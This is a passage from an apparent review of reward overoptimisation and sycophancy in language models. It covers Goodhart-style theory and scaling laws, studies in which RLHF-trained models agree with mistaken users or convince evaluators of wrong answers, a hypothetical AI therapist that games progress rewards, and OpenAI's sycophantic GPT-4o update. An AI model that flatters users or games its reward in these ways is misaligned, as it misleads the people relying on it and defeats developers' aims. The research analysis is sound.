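*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies extreme errors in the reward. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The authors prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty can raise quality without limit, provided quality has no upper limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying almost identical to the base policy and no better than it.

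Suppose the base policy gives a bizarre answer once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 1,000 points above average. Making that answer a thousand times as common raises the average reward by 1 point but adds only 0.006 nats of KL divergence (a nat is the unit when the logarithm is natural). If rewards followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require 0.5 nats. The KL penalty therefore barely increases, and the other 999 answers in 1,000 are as good or bad as before.

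Kwa and colleagues also consider a policy that accepts only answers above some score. If errors in the score are heavy-tailed, average quality eventually falls back to the base level as the threshold rises. Errors that are independent of quality can't push it lower, because a good answer needs a smaller error in its favour than a bad one does to pass. Average quality can fall below the base level only if error and quality are linked, as in the missing brother example, where raters overvalue the wrong answer.

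The open reward models they tested showed little sign of heavy tails. Scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but using the best of these 1 per cent of the time would have produced a KL divergence of more than 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They note that errors in real reward models are probably not independent of quality, so light tails are only partly reassuring.

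### The rise and fall of true reward

Measuring overoptimisation with people is expensive, because every stage of training needs fresh judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by replacing people with a fixed "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and tracked the gold score along the way.

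The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold score with two simple curves. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and let $a$ and $b$ be constants fitted to the data:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d).$$

Both formulas give the gain over the initial policy, which peaks where the slope is zero. The slope is $a - 2bd$ for best-of-N and $a - b\ln d - b$ for reinforcement learning.

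| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $a/2b$ | $e^{a/b - 1}$ |
| Gain at the peak | $a^2/4b$ | $b\,e^{a/b - 1}$ |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | $a/b$ | $e^{a/b}$ |

For best-of-N, the KL divergence depends only on N and equals $\ln N - (N-1)/N$. With the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Losing the whole gain would take four times the KL divergence, or about 200 billion answers, so it is hard to do by accident. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the initial policy, because each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced.

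Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well.

Larger reward models had higher gold scores. For reinforcement learning, $a$ could stay the same for every size of reward model, while $b$ fell roughly logarithmically with size. A small fall in $b$ has a large effect. If $a$ is 1, lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak gain from 1.36 to 1.79 and moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7 nats to 20 nats.

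More comparisons also helped, though the effect was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of distinct comparisons from 2,000 helped, but repeating the same 2,000 four times did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

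In these experiments, adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given distance from the initial policy, but not the gold score. Its effect on true quality was like that of stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same result, so a distance that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for the other.

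They explain the two constants by different kinds of error. Random error makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, which lowers $a$. If quality and error both follow bell curves with a mean of zero, an answer with proxy score $r$ has an expected quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid r] = r\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

With equal variances, half of any apparent gain is real, however high the score, so this effect can't make answers worse. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality, and so most of $b$, to answers unlike those in the training comparisons. A reward model might learn that longer answers are better because that was true of every length in its training data, and then apply the rule to lengths at which it is false. In other experiments with the InstructGPT setup, Gao and colleagues had seen optimised policies write very long answers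 where a short one would have been better.

### What a gold model leaves out

One of the paper's examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers, according to a small proxy, was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34, as expected from ordinary overoptimisation. But the best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer.

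A gold model is also a reward model, with its own mistaken preferences. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect differences between the labels and what people want, including cases where raters pick an answer that only appears to meet their wishes. If the gold model had a positive reward tilt, it would score growing sycophancy as improvement, and the curve could keep rising while users got worse answers. The proxy and gold models also had the same architecture and may have shared errors, and the labels lacked the inconsistency of human raters. The curves therefore measure how far a reward model departs from its labels under optimisation, and probably understate the total loss of quality.

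Later work found the same pattern with a more independent check. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. An AI rater checked each answer against a rubric, a list of points specific to the question. Three stronger models from different companies served as judges, applying the same rubric to detect false credit. When the rater was GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak model, the share of newly credited medical points that all three judges rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. With a stronger rater, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

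On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak rater peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong rater was still improving at the end. The decline did not show in the weak rater's own scores, which kept rising until the end or very close to it.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation and similar methods have no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that quality still rises and then falls as optimisation increases. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summaries beat the reference summaries in the dataset.

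With looser penalties, performance often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data and then declined. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model hardly deteriorated under one of the three methods. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that their formula is better.

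The reason for the decline lies in what the comparisons leave open. These methods treat the change in an answer's probability as its reward, which in the notation used here is

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)},$$

up to a constant. The training loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of two compared answers, and so only on the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose one rater prefers agreeing with the man about the 24 hours and another prefers correcting him, and the base policy gives both answers equally often. The loss is lowest when the two answers remain equally likely. A policy that gives each half the time achieves this, but so does one that gives each 0.1 per cent of the time and spends the other 99.8 per cent on an answer that no rater ever saw.

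Rafailov and colleagues confirmed in a small artificial problem that training moves probability to sequences outside the data. In their language models, the accuracy with which a policy's implied rewards predicted preferences was only weakly related to the quality of its summaries. These experiments show that removing the reward model doesn't remove overoptimisation. But because they used summaries judged by another AI model, they don't show which features of a chat assistant would suffer.

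### How much optimisation the data can support

If a reward model is reliable only near its training data, more data should allow more optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much more. In their model, true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a dataset contains $M$ comparisons, and the policy may move at most $K$ nats from the base policy. A fraction $p$ of all possible answers is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that the gain in average true reward can't exceed

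$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The part with $K$ comes from the limit on how far the policy may move, which applies regardless of how much information is available. The other part comes from the limited information in the comparisons. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and provide no information about the rest, so a policy can do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those compared. The expected maximum of many draws from a bell curve grows very slowly with the number of draws. A construction shows that a well-chosen set of comparisons can come within a constant factor of the limit.

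In the most generous case, where every answer is relevant to every prompt, the limit on the gain is 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000. Five hundred times as much data raises the limit by 37 per cent. The KL budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the data justifies about 0.7 nats more.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the predicted growth with $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold reward. Growth with $\ln M$ explained 99.0 per cent, too close to tell the two apart, while growth in proportion to $M$ explained only 57 per cent. For the larger proxies, statistical tests favoured the square root. Both logarithmic formulas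 support the main practical conclusion that returns to data diminish sharply.

They reweighted or selected existing answers rather than training a policy, and they plan to test human preferences and policy training next. Their "true reward" is also a gold model's score, so it has the same blind spots as Gao and colleagues' measure.

Collecting new comparisons during training also has limits. Gao and colleagues calculated that, if their constants stay the same, splitting optimisation into $k$ stages with a new reward model for each adds $b\,d \ln k$ to the final gold score. Going from one stage to two would therefore help as much as going from two to four. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a proxy that predicted only an expert model's numerical scores. Updating the proxy restored its agreement with the expert, but the policy overoptimised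 each new version within 200 training steps.

### How answers grow longer

Length is the easiest of these effects to see, because anyone can count words. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which rewarding length alone reproduced most of RLHF's measured improvement over fine-tuning on examples.

The extra words are often unnecessary. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO training doubled the average answer length of an 8-billion-parameter model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A length-aware version of the algorithm raised the model's score on a chat benchmark from 77.2 to 92.8, a gain at least comparable to that of ordinary training, with answers averaging 1,178 tokens.

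*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that average answers grew from about 1,900 and 2,400 tokens to about 4,900 during training on legal and financial questions, whichever AI model acted as the rater. The researchers used no effective KL penalty and could not tell useful detail from padding, so it is unclear whether the longer answers were worse. Raters are not the only cause of such growth. According to a study quoted in *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a bias in the GRPO algorithm also lengthens answers, especially wrong ones.

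Weaker models seem to depend on length more. Rafailov and colleagues found that an answer's length predicted the reward implied by the policy much better in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, and better when the policy had to stay close to its base. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or one that must stay close to its base, relies on the simplest features available. Adding a penalty for length changed the curve but did not prevent overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

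An unnecessary paragraph does a patient reader little harm. But the man may never reach the sentence telling him to call the police if it comes after six paragraphs of reassurance.

### A reward that omits something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general model of this kind of competition. In the model, a person values $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the reward includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point, more of one attribute means less of another.

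One example is a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and the well-being of the community, but they reward only revenue and engagement quality. Overall value rises at first, levels off, and then falls as the system keeps reducing variety and well-being to increase the two things it is rewarded for.

Rewarding only one of two attributes can improve an answer at first and then make it worse. Suppose an answer's value is $x + y$, where $x$ is its warmth and $y$ is its accuracy, and limited space requires $x^2 + y^2 \le 100$. An accurate but cold answer with $x = 2$ and $y = 9.8$ has a value of 11.8. Rewarding only warmth raises the value at first, to 14.1 when warmth and accuracy are both 7.1. Continuing to $x = 10$ leaves no accuracy and a value of 10, which is less than at the start.

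Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation converges, every attribute left out of the reward ends at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the system could trade some of it away for more of what the reward includes.

That alone need not be a disaster, because the lowest possible level may be tolerable. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. One condition is that any change to the world, taken far enough in any direction, becomes either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are a typical cause, since each further unit of a rewarded attribute adds less value while the sacrifices continue. Then, for any level of harm, fully optimising the incomplete reward does at least that much harm if an omitted attribute's minimum is low enough, whichever algorithm is used.

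### Do these conditions hold for a chat assistant?

Rewards for chat answers rarely omit correctness altogether. The raters in the worked example noticed a fifth of errors, which was enough to give correctness a positive weight, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to their reward. But it nearly applies on questions where hardly any rater could spot the mistake, and a written rubric can omit an attribute completely.

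Mahmoud and colleagues found signs of this even with their stronger AI rater. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges who didn't preferred the original model's. The trained model had improved mainly in completeness and had become less factually accurate, concise and relevant. Most of the rubric's points rewarded including particular content, so an answer could score higher by making more claims, each of which might be wrong. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, so other causes are possible.

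Qualities such as warmth and accuracy sometimes compete in chat, because answers have a maximum length and readers have limited patience. But they usually don't conflict, and a kind correction needs only a few more words than a blunt one. A base policy also probably doesn't use its space as well as it could, so early training can improve several qualities together. That fits the initial rise in the measured curves.

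The theorem concerns full optimisation, which is less realistic. Developers limit how far the policy moves, and they can stop when an independent measure of quality begins to fall.

Unlimited loss fits agreeableness least well, because a policy can't agree more than 100 per cent of the time on a single prompt. In the earlier invented figures for the missing brother, agreeing scored −10 and correcting scored 3, so a policy that agrees half the time averages −3.5. Optimising further for agreement alone can lower that average to −10 but no further, though a score of −10 may still mean that a search starts a day late. Over many conversations, the harm may accumulate as people act on what they heard, and scoring each answer separately doesn't measure this.

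Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how even a slight error in the reward can lead to bad results over a longer period. This can happen when a policy can repeatedly earn a small reward for progress but can reach the real goal only rarely. Their hypothetical example is an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. In treatment, patients practise resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A reward learned from therapists' choices would probably give some credit for the short exercises, since they lead towards recovery. But a cured patient stops coming, so the AI could earn the highest total reward by repeating the one-minute exercise for ever.

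## Whether training on approval makes models more agreeable

If optimisation works as the formulas predict, it should increase agreement on prompts where agreeing answers have the higher average reward and reduce it where corrections do. Researchers have tested this by increasing the optimisation pressure and measuring how often answers agree with the user. They have found changes in both directions, as well as a good deal of sycophancy in models not yet trained on approval.

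### Optimising against Claude 2's reward model

Sharma and colleagues had access to the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, its main assistant in 2023. Anthropic had trained this reward model on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. The researchers measured three kinds of sycophancy:

- Feedback sycophancy is how much more positive a model's comments on a text become when the user claims to like or to have written it, compared with when the user claims the opposite.
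- Answer sycophancy is how far a user's tentative opinion about a factual question changes the model's accuracy.
- Mimicry sycophancy is how often a model repeats a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem, although it can name the poet when asked directly.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" measured sycophancy under best-of-N sampling and during reinforcement learning. For best-of-N, a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful generated 32 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best of the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32. The reinforcement learning measurements covered the training of Claude 2 and of an older 52-billion-parameter assistant with its own reward model.

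| Kind of sycophancy | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning, Claude 2 | Reinforcement learning, older assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Answer | Fell | No rise reported | Rose |
| Mimicry | Fell | Rose | No clear trend |

Only feedback sycophancy rose every time, possibly because a rater can look up who wrote a poem but not how good an argument is. It is less clear why mimicry fell in best-of-N but rose in reinforcement learning with the same reward model. The mix of training prompts may matter, because a habit learned on some prompts during reinforcement learning can carry over to others, whereas best-of-N treats each prompt separately.

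Even where sycophancy fell, the reward model could have reduced it further. Sharma and colleagues made a second version, without changing the network, by starting each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant promises to give them. Best-of-N consistently selected less sycophantic answers with this version than with the ordinary one. The network could therefore detect at least some sycophancy, but its ordinary scores did not penalise it enough.

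On the set of 266 misconceptions, the reward model scored a response that persuasively agreed with the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing response, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45 per cent of the time.

Sharma and colleagues then instructed a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 answers from it for each misconception, and used the reward model to pick the best one. This made the answers more truthful overall, but on the hardest misconceptions the chosen answer was still sycophantic about 75 per cent of the time. A perfect selector would have chosen a sycophantic answer about 25 per cent of the time, because for those misconceptions none of the 4,096 answers corrected the user. So for about half of the hardest misconceptions, the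 reward model scored a sycophantic answer above an available truthful one.

### Prompts where optimisation reduces agreement

The effect on individual prompts can differ from these averages. In the test by Shapira and colleagues, the reward tilted towards sycophantic answers on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer. Best-of-N sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

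On most of these prompts, selecting for a reward learned from human preferences made the model more likely to correct the user. This is evidence that training on approval doesn't always make models more agreeable.

The overall effect depends on the share of prompts with a positive tilt and on how often the model already agrees, so the same rewards can make one model more sycophantic and another less. Suppose the tilt is positive on 35 per cent of prompts, and optimisation multiplies the odds of agreement by four on those and divides them by four on the rest. If the model starts out agreeing half the time where the tilt is positive and a tenth of the time elsewhere, overall agreement rises from 24 to 30 per cent. If the starting rates are the other way round, it falls from 36 to 24 per cent.

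Shapira and colleagues also compared a Llama 3 model before and after reinforcement learning, and found the later version more sycophantic across the whole set of prompts. This comparison covered only one pair of models. Their questions also had checkable answers, so the share of prompts with a positive tilt could be quite different for moral questions or family quarrels.

AI raters can also make models more or less agreeable. In the rubric experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, stressing values chosen for their likely link to sycophancy increased inappropriate agreement, while stressing randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

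### Answers that became more convincing but no more correct

A model can also win approval with wrong answers when the user has expressed no opinion. Wen and colleagues had evaluators judge answers under a time limit and compared their judgements before and after RLHF. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about a long passage and another to write programs. For the passage task, they used two reward models in separate runs, a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and one trained on people's judgements of similar answers.

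In all three runs, approval rose and correctness barely changed. The table gives the rise in approval and the percentage of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
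| Passage, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The evaluators spent about as long on each answer as before, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

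Later work has weakened the case that ordinary RLHF would do the same. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models in the passage task were never given the passage. The model being trained received only a shortened version, which lacked the information needed for about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward models had no basis for rewarding correct answers.

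They repeated the run with the general reward model, but this time gave both models the full passage and used the newer Llama 3.1, which reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept Llama 3.1 but withheld the passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

The two results are compatible. A rater who can't see the passage almost never notices errors, so the earlier formula gives correctness almost no weight. The original experiment shows what happens near that extreme, and the repeat shows how much changes when the rater has the relevant facts. The original paper's first author told Chandna and colleagues that the judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole text either. They reply that those judges had other help in working out which answer was right.

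They did not repeat the human evaluation, the run with the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment, though they found that roughly a third of the programming problems had also been cut short. So it is still true that people accepted more wrong answers from the models that Wen and colleagues trained, but it is unclear how often a developer who supplies the full text would get such a model.

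### Training for warmth

Raters like warmth, so training on approval could increase agreement indirectly by making models warmer. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the link between warmth and agreement without using raters or rewards. They rewrote replies from real conversations with AI in a warmer style, trying to keep the content the same, and fine-tuned five models on the results, from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o.

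They then asked the original and the warm models questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rate was.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
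| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The man with the missing brother is in the last group, since he is frightened and wrong about the 24 hours.

Fine-tuning in general doesn't seem to be the cause. When Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the same replies in a cold, concise style and trained three of the models on them, the changes in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on general knowledge. The warm models apparently kept their knowledge but used it less when that meant contradicting someone.

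A likely explanation is that warmth and agreement go together in the human writing that models learn from, because people often soften or avoid unwelcome truths to stay on good terms. Instructing the original models to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. Under the earlier covariance formula, rewarding warmth also increases whatever tends to accompany it, so raters could make a model more sycophantic without ever preferring a wrong answer.

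The experiment doesn't show that this happens in RLHF, where raters may also penalise the errors. The rewriting may have softened some corrections as well as the tone, in which case the models learned some of their agreement directly from the examples.

### Sycophancy before preference training

Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of its reinforcement learning, but studies disagree about whether pretrained models are sycophantic too. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) summarises the dispute. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found the same tendency in Google's larger PaLM models, and found that instruction tuning increased it. But when the pseudonymous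 writer nostalgebraist repeated one of Perez's tests on OpenAI's pretrained models that year, those models showed little or no sycophancy, and only later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users.

A model trained only to continue text could learn to agree by imitation. If a message begins by describing a committed environmentalist and then asks for a view on nuclear power, the most probable continuation may be one that person would agree with.

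In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three small models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. They used three tests. The first counts how often a model abandons a right answer as the user's objections become more forceful. The second counts how often it sides with the user's opinion, so a model that ignored the opinion would score about 50. The third counts how often its advice on personal matters validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

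| Test | Model | Pretrained | After example answers | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a right answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Siding with an opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
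| Personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Across all nine, the average increase was about 0.3 points. Fine-tuning on example answers had a much larger effect on personal advice, adding 27 to 35 points. The largest increase after fine-tuning was in OLMo 3's tendency to side with opinions, and most of it came during training with verifiable rewards, which followed preference training.

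Yang and colleagues also looked for the source in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. The example answers and the preference data scored about the same on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many example answers. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets consisted of example answers, and those built around personas tended to score highly. The preference data still pushed slightly towards agreement, since chosen answers scored higher on average than rejected ones for all three models.

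Raters may still have influenced the example answers, because many were written by larger AI models that had already gone through preference training. One company's raters can therefore affect the examples given to another company's model. Yang and colleagues can't measure this influence because the training details of the larger models aren't public.

### Influence and firmness

Part of the disagreement about origins comes from counting changed answers. Yao and colleagues point out that a model changes its answer only if the user's suggestion has more influence than the model's own preference for its answer. Let $p(a)$ be the probability of the model's own answer and $p(b)$ that of the answer the user suggests. The model's lead is

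$$\text{lead} = \ln p(a) - \ln p(b),$$

and the push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces this lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead.

Suppose a model asked about missing persons gives the correct answer 80 per cent of the time and the mistaken 24-hour rule 20 per cent of the time. The correct answer leads by 1.39 in log-odds, so if pressure from the user shifts the log-odds by 2 towards the wrong answer, the wrong answer becomes more likely. If further training raises the correct answer to 99 per cent, its lead becomes 4.6, and the same pressure leaves the model right about 93 per cent of the time. The model changes its answer less often, although the user shifts the log-odds by the same amount.

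Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to measure both quantities in 13 versions of five model families. Post-training made the typical lead 2 to 20 times as large. A larger lead can make a model look less sycophantic without reducing the influence of users' claims, and it also makes wrong answers harder to correct.

When the user's claim came before the question, it swayed even the pretrained models, and a professor's claim swayed them more than one from a stranger who was usually wrong. Later training mostly kept this ranking of sources. In three model families, it also raised the influence of users and professors from about 1 unit of log-odds above a bare mention of the answer to between 2 and 4. The Llama family showed little increase. Susceptibility to suggestion may start very early. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) describes research in which suggested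 answers began to sway an OLMo 2 model within the first few billion tokens of pretraining.

When the user objected to an answer with only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", giving no reason or alternative, the three pretrained models that the researchers could test mostly kept their answers. The finished models gave up more than half of the right answers they held loosely, and between 6 and 52 per cent of those they held most firmly. Preference training wasn't always responsible for this tendency to back down. In Tülu 3, it was strongest after fine-tuning on example answers, and preference training reduced it. In OLMo 2, it increased at every stage.

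This conflicts with the results of Yang and colleagues, whose pretrained models gave up right answers more often than the later versions. Yang and colleagues used objections that grew more forceful and could include arguments and citations, and had another AI model judge the replies, whereas Yao and colleagues used one bare objection and read the probabilities of the answer letters. Pretrained models also often write malformed replies in conversation, which makes both measurements less certain. Other studies disagree too. According to Yao and colleagues, one found that small pretrained models gave in to a bare challenge about half the time, and another found that giving in grew mainly during preference training.

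### How the explanations fit together

These explanations can all be partly right. Pretraining teaches a model to treat a person's claim as evidence, which is often sensible. Example answers teach it to respond like an assistant, which can include apologising and giving way. Preference training then raises or lowers agreement, depending on whether agreeable answers earn higher or lower rewards.

Preference training can push a model towards agreement more than the measured change suggests, because a model that already agrees most of the time has little room to agree more. SmolLM3 sided with users' opinions 91.8 per cent of the time before preference training. Doubling the odds of agreement would have raised this to only 95.7 per cent, but would have taken a model at 50 per cent to 67 per cent. This limit can't explain the falls in the table, or the small changes in how often models abandoned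 right answers, where scores of 50 to 60 per cent left plenty of room in both directions.

Raters' judgements can also leave sycophancy in place without having caused it. Sharma and colleagues argue that if Claude 2's reward model had strongly penalised sycophancy, reinforcement learning should have removed it, but the sycophancy remained. The same argument applies to the models that Yang and colleagues tested.

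It is harder to tell whether a positive tilt comes from reward-model error or from the raters, because people and a reward model must judge the same answers. Sharma and colleagues did this with the misconceptions. Both the crowdworkers and the reward model became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, as expected if the reward model had accurately learned the raters' weaknesses. Shapira and colleagues did not ask people to compare the answers in their test, so the positive tilts could have come from the raters, errors in the reward models, or both.

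### Whether faithful learning counts as reward hacking

It is debatable whether sycophancy counts as reward hacking when raters prefer agreement and the reward model reproduces that preference accurately. Shapira and colleagues describe sycophancy as a feature of the preferences rather than a failure of reward modelling. They distinguish this case from one where a program checks the answers. A checker that rewards wrong answers is faulty, but a reward model trained on preferences is supposed to reproduce them, so it is working as designed if it favours agreement because raters do. On this view, "hacking" is misleading because it suggests an error that a more accurate reward model would fix.

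The opposing argument is that developers collect preferences as evidence of which answers are good, not for their own sake. Wen and colleagues treat human approval as an imperfect measure of correctness, and count it as reward hacking when a model exploits the gap between the two. Anthropic's instructions to its crowdworkers to choose the more helpful and honest answer fit this view. So does the case of the rater who believed in the 24-hour rule. That rater wanted the police to find the missing brother, so a model that learns to tell people to wait defeats the purpose of the rater's choice even though it matches that choice.

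The harder case is a rater who knows the truth and still prefers the flattering answer. The model's flattery is then reward hacking if the developer wanted correct advice, but not if the developer wanted only to please people.

Under the wider definition used here, faithful learning is reward hacking whenever it raises the score without serving the developer's goal. The stricter definition by Wang and colleagues also requires the true objective to get worse. It would include a rise in agreement with mistaken users, but not the passage-reading models whose approval rose while their correctness stayed about the same. Under either definition, checking a reward model against its raters' choices can't reveal the problem, because the two agree. Finding it requires checking the answers against the facts, such as whether the police require a 24-hour wait.

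## Cases in deployed assistants

Outsiders can't repeat the tests in the previous section on most commercial assistants, because the developers don't publish the reward models or the intermediate versions. The evidence about these products comes largely from company statements, interviews with employees and public votes. It often shows which behaviour earned a reward, but seldom how much of the final behaviour the reward caused.

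### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with an updated version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

ChatGPT's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also used fresher data and changed the memory feature, which lets the assistant use what it has learned about a person in earlier conversations.

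Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy" when combined. The company believed that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback, which sometimes favours agreeable answers, had "likely" amplified the shift.

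OpenAI did not publish the weights, but invented numbers show how scales of this kind can tip. Suppose the primary signal scores agreement with a mistaken user 0.3 lower than a correction, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 higher. If the thumbs signal has a share $s$ of the total weight and the primary signal has the rest,

$$\text{reward tilt} = 0.5\,s - 0.3\,(1-s).$$

The table applies this tilt at β = 10 to a policy that starts by agreeing half the time.

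| Weight on thumbs signal | Reward tilt | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.30 | 5% |
| 30% | −0.06 | 35% |
| 40% | +0.02 | 55% |
| 50% | +0.10 | 73% |

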